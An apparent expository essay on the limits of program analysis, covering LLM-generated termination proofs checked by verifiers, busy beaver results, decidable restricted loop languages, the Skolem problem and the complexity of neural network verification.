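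Before the final run, the organisers run the tools on the competition programs and show the teams the results so that the teams can fix bugs. This improves the tools, but it also means that the teams have already debugged them on the programs used for scoring. Separate results published by SV-COMP (2026) show that a tool's score can depend heavily on the choice of programs. On 215 Linux device drivers, PROTON scored 37 points out of a possible 257 and UAutomizer scored 201. On 32 programs that use uthash, a library for storing and looking up data in C, PROTON scored 54 out of 64 and UAutomizer scored 0.

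### From verdicts to proofs

UAutomizer accepted witnesses for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "may run forever" verdicts, 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and between 25% and 31% of each of the other three models'. GPT-5's witnesses always had the right format, so UAutomizer rejected them for their content. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it, and Sultan and colleagues used only one.

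Part of the difficulty is the format itself. As an alternative, Sultan and colleagues asked models for a condition on the inputs that describes exactly when the program runs forever. One of their examples is essentially this loop:

```
while y > 0:
    if x < 0:  y = −x − 1
    otherwise: y = y − 1
```

The loop runs forever exactly when x < −1 and y > 0. If x is −3, for instance, every pass sets y to 2, so the loop never ends. If x is −1, the first pass sets y to 0 and the loop ends. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right condition in 87% of its attempts and produced a valid graph in 80%. On 40 other programs that involve products and squares, it found the right condition in 77%.

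"Always halts" verdicts needed no proof at all in this study. The usual way to prove that a loop ends is a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to each state of the program. The number must go down with every pass and must not be negative while the loop continues. Since it can't go down forever, the loop ends. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give an example that needs a little more, if we ignore the limited size of integers in C:

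```
while x > 0:
    x = x − y
    y = y + 1
```

If x starts at 5 and y at −2, then x goes 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2, −2, and the loop ends. No expression of the form ax + by + c works as a ranking function here, because x can rise before it falls. But the loop has two phases. While y is zero or negative, −y goes down with each pass, so this phase must end. After that y is positive, so x goes down with each pass until the loop ends. The pair (−y, x) therefore proves that the loop always halts.

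Li and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposes such a proof and other software checks it. The system first confirms that the model hasn't changed the program and has stated every condition a proof needs. UAutomizer then tests whether those conditions always hold. For the loop above, the model once proposed x − 2 instead of x for the second phase. UAutomizer found that this fails when x and y are both 1, because −y and x − 2 are then both negative even though the loop has another pass to run. The system sent this counterexample back to the model, which corrected the proof.

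The system, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved that 333 of 358 programs halt, 302 of them at the first attempt. PROTON proved 311, and the two together proved 346. Li and colleagues also tried two other models on 170 of the programs. GPT-5.5 proved 163 and Claude Opus 4.7 proved 160. So models can often give a proof as well as an answer if a checker shows them their mistakes. However, these programs have only one loop each, all of them were known to halt, and some are counted twice because the two collections overlap.

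A checked proof also shows that the answer for a particular program is correct, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable. If a model is right about 98% of benchmark programs, a user can't tell from that figure alone whether it is right about theirs.

### Random programs

People choose the programs in a benchmark, so one alternative is to draw programs at random. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions in a small language. Its instructions can set and change a few numbers, jump to other instructions, publish values, and perform a forbidden operation. Only 1.6% of the programs ever performed the forbidden operation.

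He then tried the obvious test, which runs a program for a fixed number of steps and declares it safe if it has done nothing forbidden. With a limit of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. With 16 steps it missed 2.9% of the longest unsafe programs, and with 32 steps it missed 0.2%. With 64 steps it missed two programs in the whole sample, and with 128 or more it missed none. So longer programs need longer tests, but random programs that do something forbidden usually do it early.

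These error rates leave out the programs whose true behaviour Pérez-Acle's methods could not establish. A program that behaves in a complicated way for a very long time is more likely to be left out than to be counted as an error, so the test's true error rate is probably somewhat higher.

Longer tests did not remove one kind of false alarm in checking confidentiality, the rule that published values must not depend on a secret bit. Suppose a program publishes the number 1 every two steps if the secret is 0 and every three steps if it is 1. Either way, it publishes an endless sequence of 1s, so it complies. But after 12 steps one run has published six 1s and the other four, so a test that compares them finds a difference. After 1,200 steps the runs have published 600 and 400, and the test still finds a difference.

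At every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. At limits of 1,024 and 4,096 steps, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence at two different speeds. The test made no mistakes on compliant programs when both runs stopped within the limit.

Pérez-Acle also wrote a generator that takes the code of any checker and produces a program that, like D, does the opposite of what the checker predicts. He tried it on eight checkers, which had to predict whether the program would perform the forbidden operation within a given number of steps, and repeated the test at eight step limits. The checker that ran the program for all the steps was always right. At every limit, each of the others was wrong about the program written against it, including one that ran the program for half the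 steps and one that searched its text for the forbidden operation. These hard programs are only a few hundred characters long, but a random draw would practically never produce one.

Random programs are a poor guide to the ones people write. An ordinary program may process a thousand records before it reaches a faulty line, so a test of 128 steps would miss the fault. But a programmer usually has some reason to think that a loop will end, and a tool may be able to find it too. Pérez-Acle warns that sampling programs differently would give different rates.

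### Almost all machines of one type

Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov showed in 2006 that halting is decidable for almost all Turing machines of one standard type, meaning that the share of machines their method settles approaches 100% as the number of states grows. These machines start at the left end of a tape, and a machine that moves off that end crashes, which doesn't count as halting.

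Suppose we choose each instruction of a machine at random. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, each instruction is new, so the next move is equally likely to be left or right. Half the machines therefore crash on the first step by moving left off the end of the tape. A walk that moves by coin flips falls off the end within 100 steps about 92% of the time, and it is certain to fall off eventually. A machine with a great many states is very unlikely to return to an earlier state or halt within its first 100 steps, or within any other fixed number of steps. So we can run a machine until it crashes, halts or enters a state for the second time. If it crashes or halts, we know the answer, and if it repeats a state, we answer "unknown". As machines get larger, the share that crash before halting or repeating a state approaches 100%.

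The method works because a typical machine whose tape has one end runs off that end and crashes before it computes anything of interest. The argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because the machine can't run off it. A simple check still settles some of these machines, since a machine with no instruction that leads to the halting state never halts. With two tape symbols, about 13.5% of large random machines have no such instruction.

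In other languages, the share of programs that a checker gets wrong can't shrink to zero as programs get longer. Perl, for example, lets a program read any text placed after a mark that ends its code. For any checker that always gives a verdict on halting, a programmer can write a version of Strachey's program P that includes this extra text when it reads its own text. The checker is then wrong about the program whatever text follows the mark. A fixed share of all long texts begin with this program, so the checker's share of errors on them never falls below that. But if the program has 300 characters and each can be any of 100 symbols, that share is 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰, too small to notice in practice.

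So whether a statement about "almost all programs" is true depends on the language and on how one counts programs. Neither result establishes how often a checker would fail on a company's code.

### Every machine with five states

Researchers have also determined whether every machine up to a certain size halts, instead of sampling. In 1962, Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver number S(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that halts when started on a blank tape. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any such machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never halts.

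Individual values can still be found. S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that runs for this many steps, but nobody could rule out a longer-running machine that also halts. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

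There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. Blanchard and colleagues left out machines that couldn't change the result, which reduced the number to 181,385,789, and the proof assistant Coq checked whether each of these halts. Most of the work went into the machines that never halt. The proof handles almost all of them with programs that each settle a large family of machines. Most of these programs use abstract interpretation, with sets of possible states and tapes in place of intervals.

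None of these programs could decide thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them eventually enters a repeating pattern, but only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered this by running it step by step. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq. The thirteen were only about one machine in 14 million, but S(5) remained unproved until all thirteen proofs were found.

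Six-state machines are much harder to settle. One halts after more steps than a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos, so simulating it step by step until it halts is infeasible. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* (2026) lists 1,314 machines as still unsettled in January 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. A later count on the wiki gives 608.

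One of them, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if it ever has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, it almost certainly never halts, but proving that it doesn't seems to require new mathematics. Nobody can determine S(6) without settling whether Antihydra halts.

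With more states, machines can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 748-state machine that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is free of contradictions, the second machine runs forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF can't prove this, so ZF can't prove the value of S(748) either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't even determine S(20).

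## Restricted programs for which exact answers exist

Whether the Turing machine Antihydra halts is hard to settle, partly because its tape is unlimited. If a machine has a fixed amount of memory, we can always find out whether it halts, at least in principle. Restricting loops or arithmetic also makes some questions decidable, though looser restrictions usually leave fewer of them decidable.

### Finite memory

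A program's configuration is the contents of its memory and the instruction it has reached, which together determine what it does next. If a configuration takes up m bits, there are at most 2ᵐ of them, so a program still running after 2ᵐ steps must have repeated one. If it receives no input during its run, it will then loop forever. We can therefore decide whether such a program halts by running it for 2ᵐ steps and answering "runs forever" if it hasn't stopped.

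Other questions about such programs are decidable too. We can draw a point for each configuration and an arrow from it to the next one. The program performs a forbidden operation exactly when the arrows lead from its starting point to a configuration that performs it. Pérez-Acle used graph methods like this to classify all 2,744 three-state machines of one type. Of these, 1,850 never perform the forbidden operation, 1,452 keep a secret bit confidential, and 392 respond to every input.

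Strictly speaking, the halting theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. But deciding whether a program halts by running it through all its configurations is feasible only for tiny programs. A program with 64 bits of state, enough to store eight letters of text, can have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ configurations, and going through them at a billion steps a second would take about 585 years. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, and its number of configurations has about 41 billion digits.

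Faster methods work for many programs, but none works for all of them. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker needs about m bits of state to always be right about whether programs with m bits of state perform a forbidden operation. If a checker needed less, someone could write a program like D that fits within m bits, runs the checker on its own text, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. So no laptop can run a checker that is always right about programs that fit on a laptop with slightly more memory.

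Exact analysis of a finite system is still feasible when most of its details don't matter to the question. The cache analysis by Monniaux and his colleagues is an example. Suppose a cache holds four blocks of data, ordered from the most to the least recently used. If it holds a, b, c, d and the program reads d, the order becomes d, a, b, c. If the program then reads a new block e, the oldest block drops out, which leaves e, d, a, b. To determine whether a is still in the cache, the analysis only needs to know which blocks the program has used since it last used a, not their order. If several such sets are possible at some point in the program, the analysis can discard any set that contains one of the others and is contained in another, without changing the answer.

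The remaining imprecision comes from ignoring the values of variables. Suppose a program twice runs "if flag is set, read a, otherwise read b". It reads the same block both times, so the second read always hits the cache. Because the analysis ignores the flag's value, it also allows for reading a and then b, so it can't rule out a miss. According to Monniaux, tracking values precisely would make the problem undecidable, but a model that follows procedure calls precisely and ignores values remains decidable.

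### Time limits

Even if memory is unlimited, we can find out what a program does in its first T steps by running it for that long. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, limits the computation in every transaction.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always do much better than this. For any checker that decides whether a program performs the forbidden operation within T steps, his generator of hard programs produces one like this:

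```
W:   run the checker on the text of W and the limit T
     if it outputs "safe":  perform the forbidden operation
     otherwise:  halt
```

If the checker answers early enough for W to act on the answer, the answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run for on the order of T steps when it checks W. The text of W stays short even when the step limit T is large, since raising T from a thousand to 10¹⁸ adds only 15 digits. So the time a perfect checker needs can grow exponentially with the length of the text it checks.

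Checking a program in advance therefore can't always be faster than running it for T steps in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks the forbidden operation. A faster checker must sometimes answer "unknown" or make mistakes. This limit applies only to the worst case.

### Finite, but of any size

Both methods depend on knowing the limit in advance. Suppose a program takes a number n and simulates a machine M on a tape with n cells. For each n, we can decide whether M halts without running off the tape. But no program can decide, for every M, whether such an n exists. A run that halts uses only finitely many cells, so such an n exists exactly when M halts, and the halting problem is undecidable. The same difficulty arises for a network of computers. We may be able to check a design exactly for two, three or four computers, but n computers in a row can act as a tape with n cells, so no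 method can check every design for all sizes at once.

In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved a general theorem of this kind, that no program can decide, for every sentence of predicate logic, whether it is true of some finite collection of objects. Sentences of predicate logic describe collections of objects and the relations between them, and some are true only of infinite collections. For example, "the objects are in order, and for each there is a larger one" is true of the whole numbers but not of any finite collection.

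The proof turns a machine M into a sentence about a table. Each row represents a moment in time, and each column represents a position on the tape. The sentence requires the tape to be blank in the first row, each later row to follow from the one before by M's instructions, and M to halt in some row. Some finite table satisfies the sentence exactly when M halts.

If a sentence is true of some finite collection, we can confirm this by trying all finite collections in order of size. But no program can compute the size at which we can safely stop searching, because we could then decide whether such a collection exists, which is undecidable. The sentences true of all finite collections are therefore not semi-decidable. However, the sentences true of all collections, including infinite ones, are semi-decidable because they are exactly the ones that have a proof.

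### Loops that always end

Another approach is to allow unlimited memory but restrict the loops. In 1967 Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described a language with only five instructions. Three of them set a variable to 0, add 1 to it, or copy another variable into it. The other two mark the start and end of a loop. This program doubles X:

```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

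"LOOP X" repeats the loop body as many times as the value of X on entry, even if the body changes X. If X starts at 5 and each pass adds 1 to it, the loop runs five times and X ends up as 10. Every loop ends, so every program in this language halts on every input.

Loop programs can add, multiply, raise to powers and find the x-th prime number. Meyer and Ritchie show that these programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, a class logicians had already studied, which includes almost every function people use in arithmetic.

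The text of a loop program also gives an upper limit on its running time. For a program with k instructions and no nested loops, the limit comes from doubling the largest input k times. If loops are nested two deep, each of the k steps instead raises 2 to the power of the current value. At depth three, each step replaces the current value x with a tower of x twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Meyer and Ritchie concede that such limits have no practical value. If a program really needed the time allowed at depth seven, they write, it "might just as well contain an infinite loop". The limits can also be far too high, since a program may contain deeply nested loops that never run. From depth three on, no program can always tell whether a loop program runs much faster than its nesting suggests.

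Although halting is no longer a problem, equivalence still is. Tsichritzis proved in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) that no program can decide whether two loop programs compute the same function once loops are nested two deep. Without nesting, the question is decidable. Matiyasevich's theorem that no method can tell which polynomial equations have solutions gives a short proof of the undecidable case. For the equation x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0, we write:

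```
U = x × x
V = y × y + z × z + 1
W = (U − V) + (V − U)      (a negative difference counts as 0)
Z = 1
LOOP W
    Z = 0
END
output Z
```

This program outputs 1 if x, y and z solve the equation and 0 otherwise. Addition takes one loop, while multiplication and subtraction take two nested loops each, so the whole program is nested two deep. It is equivalent to a program that always outputs 0 exactly when the equation has no solution in numbers that are zero or larger. We can write such a program for any polynomial equation, so a method for deciding equivalence would determine which equations have solutions. (Requiring numbers that are zero or larger doesn't make the problem decidable, because we could try every choice of signs for the variables.)

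The restriction does make it easier to confirm that two programs differ. We can run two loop programs on every input in turn until their outputs differ, since each run is certain to end. For unrestricted programs, neither equivalence nor difference is semi-decidable.

### Loops with linear updates

Some loops that may run forever are also open to exact analysis if their arithmetic is simple enough. In a linear loop, every pass replaces each variable with a sum of multiples of the old values, plus a constant. The loop continues as long as one or more such sums are positive. The loop with x = x − y and y = y + 1 from the discussion of ranking functions is one of these. After n passes, the value of x is

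x − n·y − n(n − 1)/2

where x and y are the starting values. The last term eventually outweighs the others and is negative, so the loop halts from every start.

The general method is likewise to write the condition as a formula in n and examine the terms that grow fastest. Suppose a loop runs while x > y, and each pass multiplies x by 3 and y by 2. Starting from x = 1 and y = 5, the loop stops at once. But 3ⁿ is larger than 5 × 2ⁿ from n = 4 on, so the loop never stops if it starts from the values these formulas give at n = 4, which are x = 81 and y = 80. To show that a loop can run forever, it is therefore enough to find starting values for which the condition holds from some n on, even if it fails earlier.

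Whether a loop always halts can depend on which starting values are allowed. The loop "while x > 0: x = 1 − 2x" halts from every whole number, but from x = 1/3 it stays at 1/3 forever. Tiwari proved in 2004 that a program can decide whether a linear loop halts from all real starting values. Braverman, in *Termination of Integer Linear Programs*, extended this to fractions, and to whole numbers if the loop adds no constants. *On Termination of Integer Linear Loops* (2014) allowed constants for a large subclass of updates. Hosseini, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Termination of Linear Loops over the Integers* (2019), proved the same for all linear loops over the whole numbers.

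The difficult starts are those where the fastest-growing part of the formula keeps coming close to zero. An example, adapted from Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, is a condition whose value after n passes is

5ⁿ × (c + 50 cos(nθ)) − 24 × 3ⁿ

for a constant c and an angle θ that never brings the cosine back to exactly the same value. If c is above 50, the value is eventually always positive. If c is below 50, it is negative again and again. If c is exactly 50, the bracket is never negative but comes as close to zero as we like, and the answer depends on how close it comes and when.

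Hosseini and colleagues avoid this calculation. They prove that if a difficult start exists, then averaging enough successive states of the loop from that start gives an easy start, from which the condition eventually holds forever. This average may not consist of whole numbers, so the rest of the proof reduces the problem to whether a certain region contains a point with whole-number coordinates, which is decidable. The method determines whether the loop halts from every start, but it doesn't give an exact description of the starts from which the loop runs forever.

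The question is decidable but still hard. *On Termination of Integer Linear Loops* notes that it is coNP-hard, which implies that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. It becomes undecidable if the loop may use different linear updates in different regions, or choose freely between two of them. It is also undecidable if the update stays linear but the condition may be any polynomial, as Xia and Zhang (2009), in *Termination of Linear Programs with Nonlinear Constraints*, proved for whole numbers. A very small loop is enough to see why:

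```
while p(x, y, z) = 0:  do nothing
```

The loop halts from every whole-number start exactly when the polynomial equation p = 0 has no whole-number solution. If the loop condition must be an inequality, p² < 1 can replace p = 0. Over the real numbers, Xia and Zhang solve some cases and conjecture that the general problem is undecidable.

### Equations that always hold

Someone who wants to understand a loop often wants more than a verdict on whether it halts. An invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point. Program A from the first section adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and we can write its loop like this:

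```
total = 0;  i = 0
repeat:
    i = i + 1
    total = total + i
```

The invariant 2 × total = i² + i holds at the start of every pass. Both sides are 0 at first, and each pass adds 2(i + 1) to both, where i is the old value. When i reaches n, the invariant gives total = n(n + 1)/2. This is the formula in program B, which is why the two programs agree.

*Polynomial Invariants for Affine Programs* (Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that finds such equations automatically for programs of any size whose assignments are all linear in the sense above, constants included. At each point in the program, it computes polynomial equations that imply every other polynomial equation that always holds there. The algorithm therefore produces a complete explanation of a certain kind for every such program.

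The algorithm assumes the program might take any branch, whatever the test says, so it misses equations that hold only because of a test. It also doesn't extend to assignments that multiply variables, since *Simple Linear Loops* (2024) notes that finding all polynomial invariants is undecidable for programs with polynomial assignments. For linear programs with recursive procedures, *Algebraic Closure of Matrix Sets Recognized by 1-VASS* (2025) lists finding all polynomial invariants as an open problem, although equations up to a fixed degree can be found.

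Invariants can also prove that a program never reaches a certain state. Bacik and colleagues use a loop that starts with x = 1 and y = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with x + y and y with the old x, which produces pairs of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. Throughout the loop, x² − xy − y² is always 1 or −1. For x = 10 and y = 6 it is 4, so the loop never reaches that pair.

### One given start

Nobody knows whether halting is decidable for a linear loop with one given start, even though this would seem easier than the question for all starts. If the loop stops when a certain sum reaches exactly 0, this is the Skolem Problem, which has been open for almost a century. Terence Tao has called the lack of an answer "faintly outrageous". The Positivity Problem is the version where the loop stops when the sum becomes negative. A method for it would also solve the Skolem Problem, because for a whole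 number v, v² − 1 is negative exactly when v is 0.

Bacik and colleagues give a concrete sequence that nobody can settle, and we can write it as a short loop in which the assignments on each line happen at the same time:

```
a, b, c, d, n = 1, 0, 1, 0, 0
while 4a + 8c + n ≠ 0:
    a, b = −4a − 7b,  7a − 4b
    c, d = 8c − d,  c + 8d
    n = n + 1
```

The values of 4a + 8c + n begin 12, 49, 374, 6003 and 21520, and some later values are negative. Since 4a + 8c is a multiple of 4, the sum can be 0 only if n is a multiple of 4. A longer argument of the same kind rules out all but every sixteenth pass. Bacik and colleagues used a computer search based on arithmetic with powers of 17 to prove that the loop doesn't halt within the first 10¹⁰⁰⁰ passes and could halt on at most one later pass. The search took about 45 seconds.

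The usual kinds of proof that a loop runs forever all fail here. Bacik and colleagues prove that for every m from 2 upwards, the sum is a multiple of m infinitely often, so we can't show that it is never 0 by finding an m that never divides it. An algorithm has also shown that polynomial equations and inequalities can't describe a region that contains the start, that no pass can leave, and in which the sum is never 0. No known theorem is strong enough to show that the growing terms in this combination never cancel closely enough to make the sum 0. If 8c becomes 4c, the terms combine into a simple product, and the researchers can prove that the loop never halts.

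The Skolem Problem is decidable for sequences in which each term depends on at most the previous four, and the Positivity Problem for those in which each term depends on at most the previous five. Bacik (2025), in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*, settled the last open case for four terms, in which the terms may be complex numbers that solve polynomial equations with integer coefficients. Dong and Shafrir (2025), in *The Skolem Problem in rings of positive characteristic*, proved that the Skolem Problem is decidable for a broad class of number systems in which adding 1 to itself often enough gives 0. Neither result covers the loop above.

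AI hasn't settled whether the Skolem Problem is decidable either. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reported that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved since September 2026. But a paper from that November, *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026), still describes the Skolem Problem as open. New proofs can change the status only of open cases like this one, because they can't make undecidable cases decidable.

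Prime numbers bear on the Skolem Problem, although the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help much with it. In *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) consider a limit that depends only on the size of the numbers that define a sequence. If no sequence, apart from some easily recognised repetitive ones, reached 0 beyond this limit, a program could decide whether any other sequence reaches 0 by checking every term up to the limit. They show that a 0 beyond the limit would have unusually few primes of a certain kind near it, which would contradict a strengthened version of Cramér's conjecture about how far apart neighbouring primes can be.

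Near 10¹⁸, Cramér's conjecture implies that gaps between primes are at most about 1,700, while the Riemann hypothesis only gives about 4 × 10¹⁰, both up to a constant factor. So proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough to get from primes to the Skolem Problem. Luca and colleagues show, without any unproved assumption, that a program can decide whether a sequence reaches 0 at any position in a certain set that contains almost all whole numbers. Even if their conjecture is right, the resulting method would be far too slow, because their limit has about 10¹²⁹ digits when the largest number that defines a sequence is 12.

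### Collatz-like rules

Even a loop with a single variable can be too hard to analyze exactly if its update depends on a remainder. The best-known example is the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 5, it gives 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. According to MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021), computers had checked this for every starting number up to nearly 300 billion billion, but no one had proved it.

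In 1972 John Conway considered rules that multiply a number by a fraction chosen according to the number's remainder on division by some fixed number. He proved that no program can decide, for every such rule and starting number, whether applying the rule repeatedly ever reaches 1.

The proof stores several counters in one number, as the exponents of different primes. For example, 72 = 2³ × 3² represents the counters 3 and 2. The rule "if the number is even, multiply it by 3/2" takes 1 from the first counter and adds it to the second. Repeating the rule turns 72 into 108, 162 and then 243 = 3⁵, which adds 3 and 2. With more primes and fractions, such rules can simulate any machine that counts up and down, and these machines can carry out every computation. Conway later turned the idea into the programming language FRACTRAN.

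Conway's theorem explains why methods for analysing linear loops don't help with loops like Antihydra, which treat odd and even numbers differently. It doesn't imply that the Collatz conjecture is unprovable, because the conjecture is about a single rule.

### What a restricted language can't do

Restricting a language so that every program halts limits what it can express. One thing it leaves out is its own interpreter, a program that takes the text of any program in the language and an input, and outputs what that program would output. Suppose a loop program I could do this for all loop programs. Then this would be a loop program too:

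```
J(p):  run I on p and p, and output the result plus 1
```

When run on its own text, J would have to output one more than it outputs, which is impossible. In an unrestricted language J would run forever here, but loop programs always halt, so the loop program I cannot exist.

An interpreter for loop programs can be written in Python or any other Turing-complete language, and it always halts. So some functions that always give an answer can't be computed by any loop program. If the interpreter is added to the loop language as a new instruction, every program still halts, but the same argument shows that the larger language can't express its own interpreter either. A loop program can, however, run other loop programs for a number of steps given as input and report whether they need more.

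Programs for the functions that the language can express may also become much longer. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that no computable limit exists on how much longer. Choose any computable function f, such as f(n) = 2ⁿ. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write an unrestricted program that uses the length of its own text:

```
Q(x):  k = f(length of the text of Q)
       list all loop programs of at most k characters as p0, p1, ..., pm
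       if x ≤ m:  run px on x, and output the result plus 1
       otherwise:  output 0
```

Q always halts because the loop programs it runs always halt. Its output differs from p0's on input 0, from p1's on input 1, and so on, so no loop program of at most k characters computes the same function. A longer loop program does, because Q outputs 0 on all but finitely many inputs, and a table can store its other outputs. If Q has 2,000 characters and f(n) is 2ⁿ, the shortest loop program that computes Q's function has more than 10⁶⁰² characters.

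The same proof works for any language in which every program halts, provided a program can recognise valid texts and the language can express finite tables. Blum's theorem doesn't establish how much longer loop programs are for functions people want to compute. Q exists only to make loop programs long, and nobody could wait for its answers on most of the inputs up to m.

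## Neural networks and AI agents: when the theorems apply

A neural network is a program, and its architecture determines which of the theorems apply to it. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, a fixed number of input values pass through a fixed sequence of layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A run takes the same number of steps on every input, so a feedforward network always halts.

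The verification problem for neural networks is to determine whether any input produces a certain kind of output. Suppose a bank uses a feedforward network to decide loan applications. The explanation that income and debts determined a refusal is false exactly when some input with the same income and debts produces an acceptance.

### Networks with a fixed number of inputs

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network with inputs x and y that computes

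ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

The last two terms always add up to y, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. Another of his networks also has three ReLU units, but it is harder to see what it does:

0.24 × ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84 × ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97 × ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07

It outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it seems to return the larger input, with a small error.

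We can check this exactly. Each ReLU unit is either on, and passes its total through, or off, and outputs 0. Wherever the same units are on, the output is a multiple of x plus a multiple of y plus a constant. The on/off patterns divide the inputs from 0 to 100 into three regions. Within each region the error changes at a constant rate, so it is largest at a corner. The largest error is 7.9, at (100, 0), where the network outputs 107.9. The three test cases didn't reveal this error because the second unit is on in all of them.

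Verification is decidable for any ReLU network. A network with k units has at most 2ᵏ combinations of on and off units, and each combination gives a set of linear inequalities that a program can solve quickly. Verification is also in NP, because a combination whose inequalities have a solution is short evidence for a "yes".

Verification is NP-hard as well, because a small network can encode a logical formula. Each letter of the formula becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. For a condition such as "a or b or not c", the expression ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. The sum of these expressions over all letters and conditions can reach 0 exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

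*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, first stated that the problem is NP-complete. It also presents a solver for such questions and applies it to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) accepts the result but points out flaws in the original proof. One flaw was that the proof used an input as the evidence for a "yes", but inputs are made of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The paper repairs this by showing that short numbers are always enough. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with just one layer. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) discusses a proof that verification remains hard in the worst case after the weights are changed at random, so the difficulty doesn't depend on finely tuned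 weights.

Smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid eˣ/(eˣ + 1), have no straight pieces, so this method doesn't work for them. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) links the verification of networks that use such functions to a question Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had found a method for deciding every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, and he asked whether one exists when statements may also use the exponential function. Isac and colleagues proved that verification is decidable for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh (a similar curve) and a logarithmic unit exactly when the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Bollig's notes from April 2026 still list it as open.

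One half of the proof is easy, because we can write all these functions in terms of the exponential. For the other half, we have to express everything in Tarski's language as verification questions, including multiplication, although a network only multiplies by constants. Logarithms make this possible by turning multiplication into addition: ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The proof also uses a known theorem that any statement in Tarski's language is equivalent to one that begins with "there is", which is the form of a verification question.

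This uncertainty matters less in practice, because real networks round their numbers. Isac and colleagues note that a version of the problem that allows a small error is NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a robust version of verification, which covers sigmoid, tanh and GELU, an activation function common in language models. A network with L bits of input has only 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a program could try them all. But even a 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 shades of grey allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ inputs, far too many to try.

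### Inputs of any length

A transformer can take texts of different lengths, so a claim about all its inputs may cover infinitely many cases. Sälzer and colleagues study whether a transformer accepts any input at all, and checking the spam filter's explanation is a special case of that question. The acceptance question also reduces to checking an explanation, because an empty list of keywords is enough for rejection exactly when the filter rejects everything. So where the acceptance question is undecidable, no program can always tell whether a list of keywords is a sufficient reason.

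The answer depends on what limits the transformer:

| Limit | Is it decidable whether the transformer accepts any input? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Bits per number grow with the logarithm of the input's length | No |
| Inputs have at most n symbols | Yes, but NP-complete or worse |
| Fixed number of bits per number | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard in general |

The proofs of undecidability use tiles. Suppose we have a finite set of tile types, and rules for which types may lie next to or below each other. We want to fill a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting and ending with given types. The triangle can be any size. No program can decide for every set of rules whether this is possible, because the rows can record the tape of a Turing machine at successive moments.

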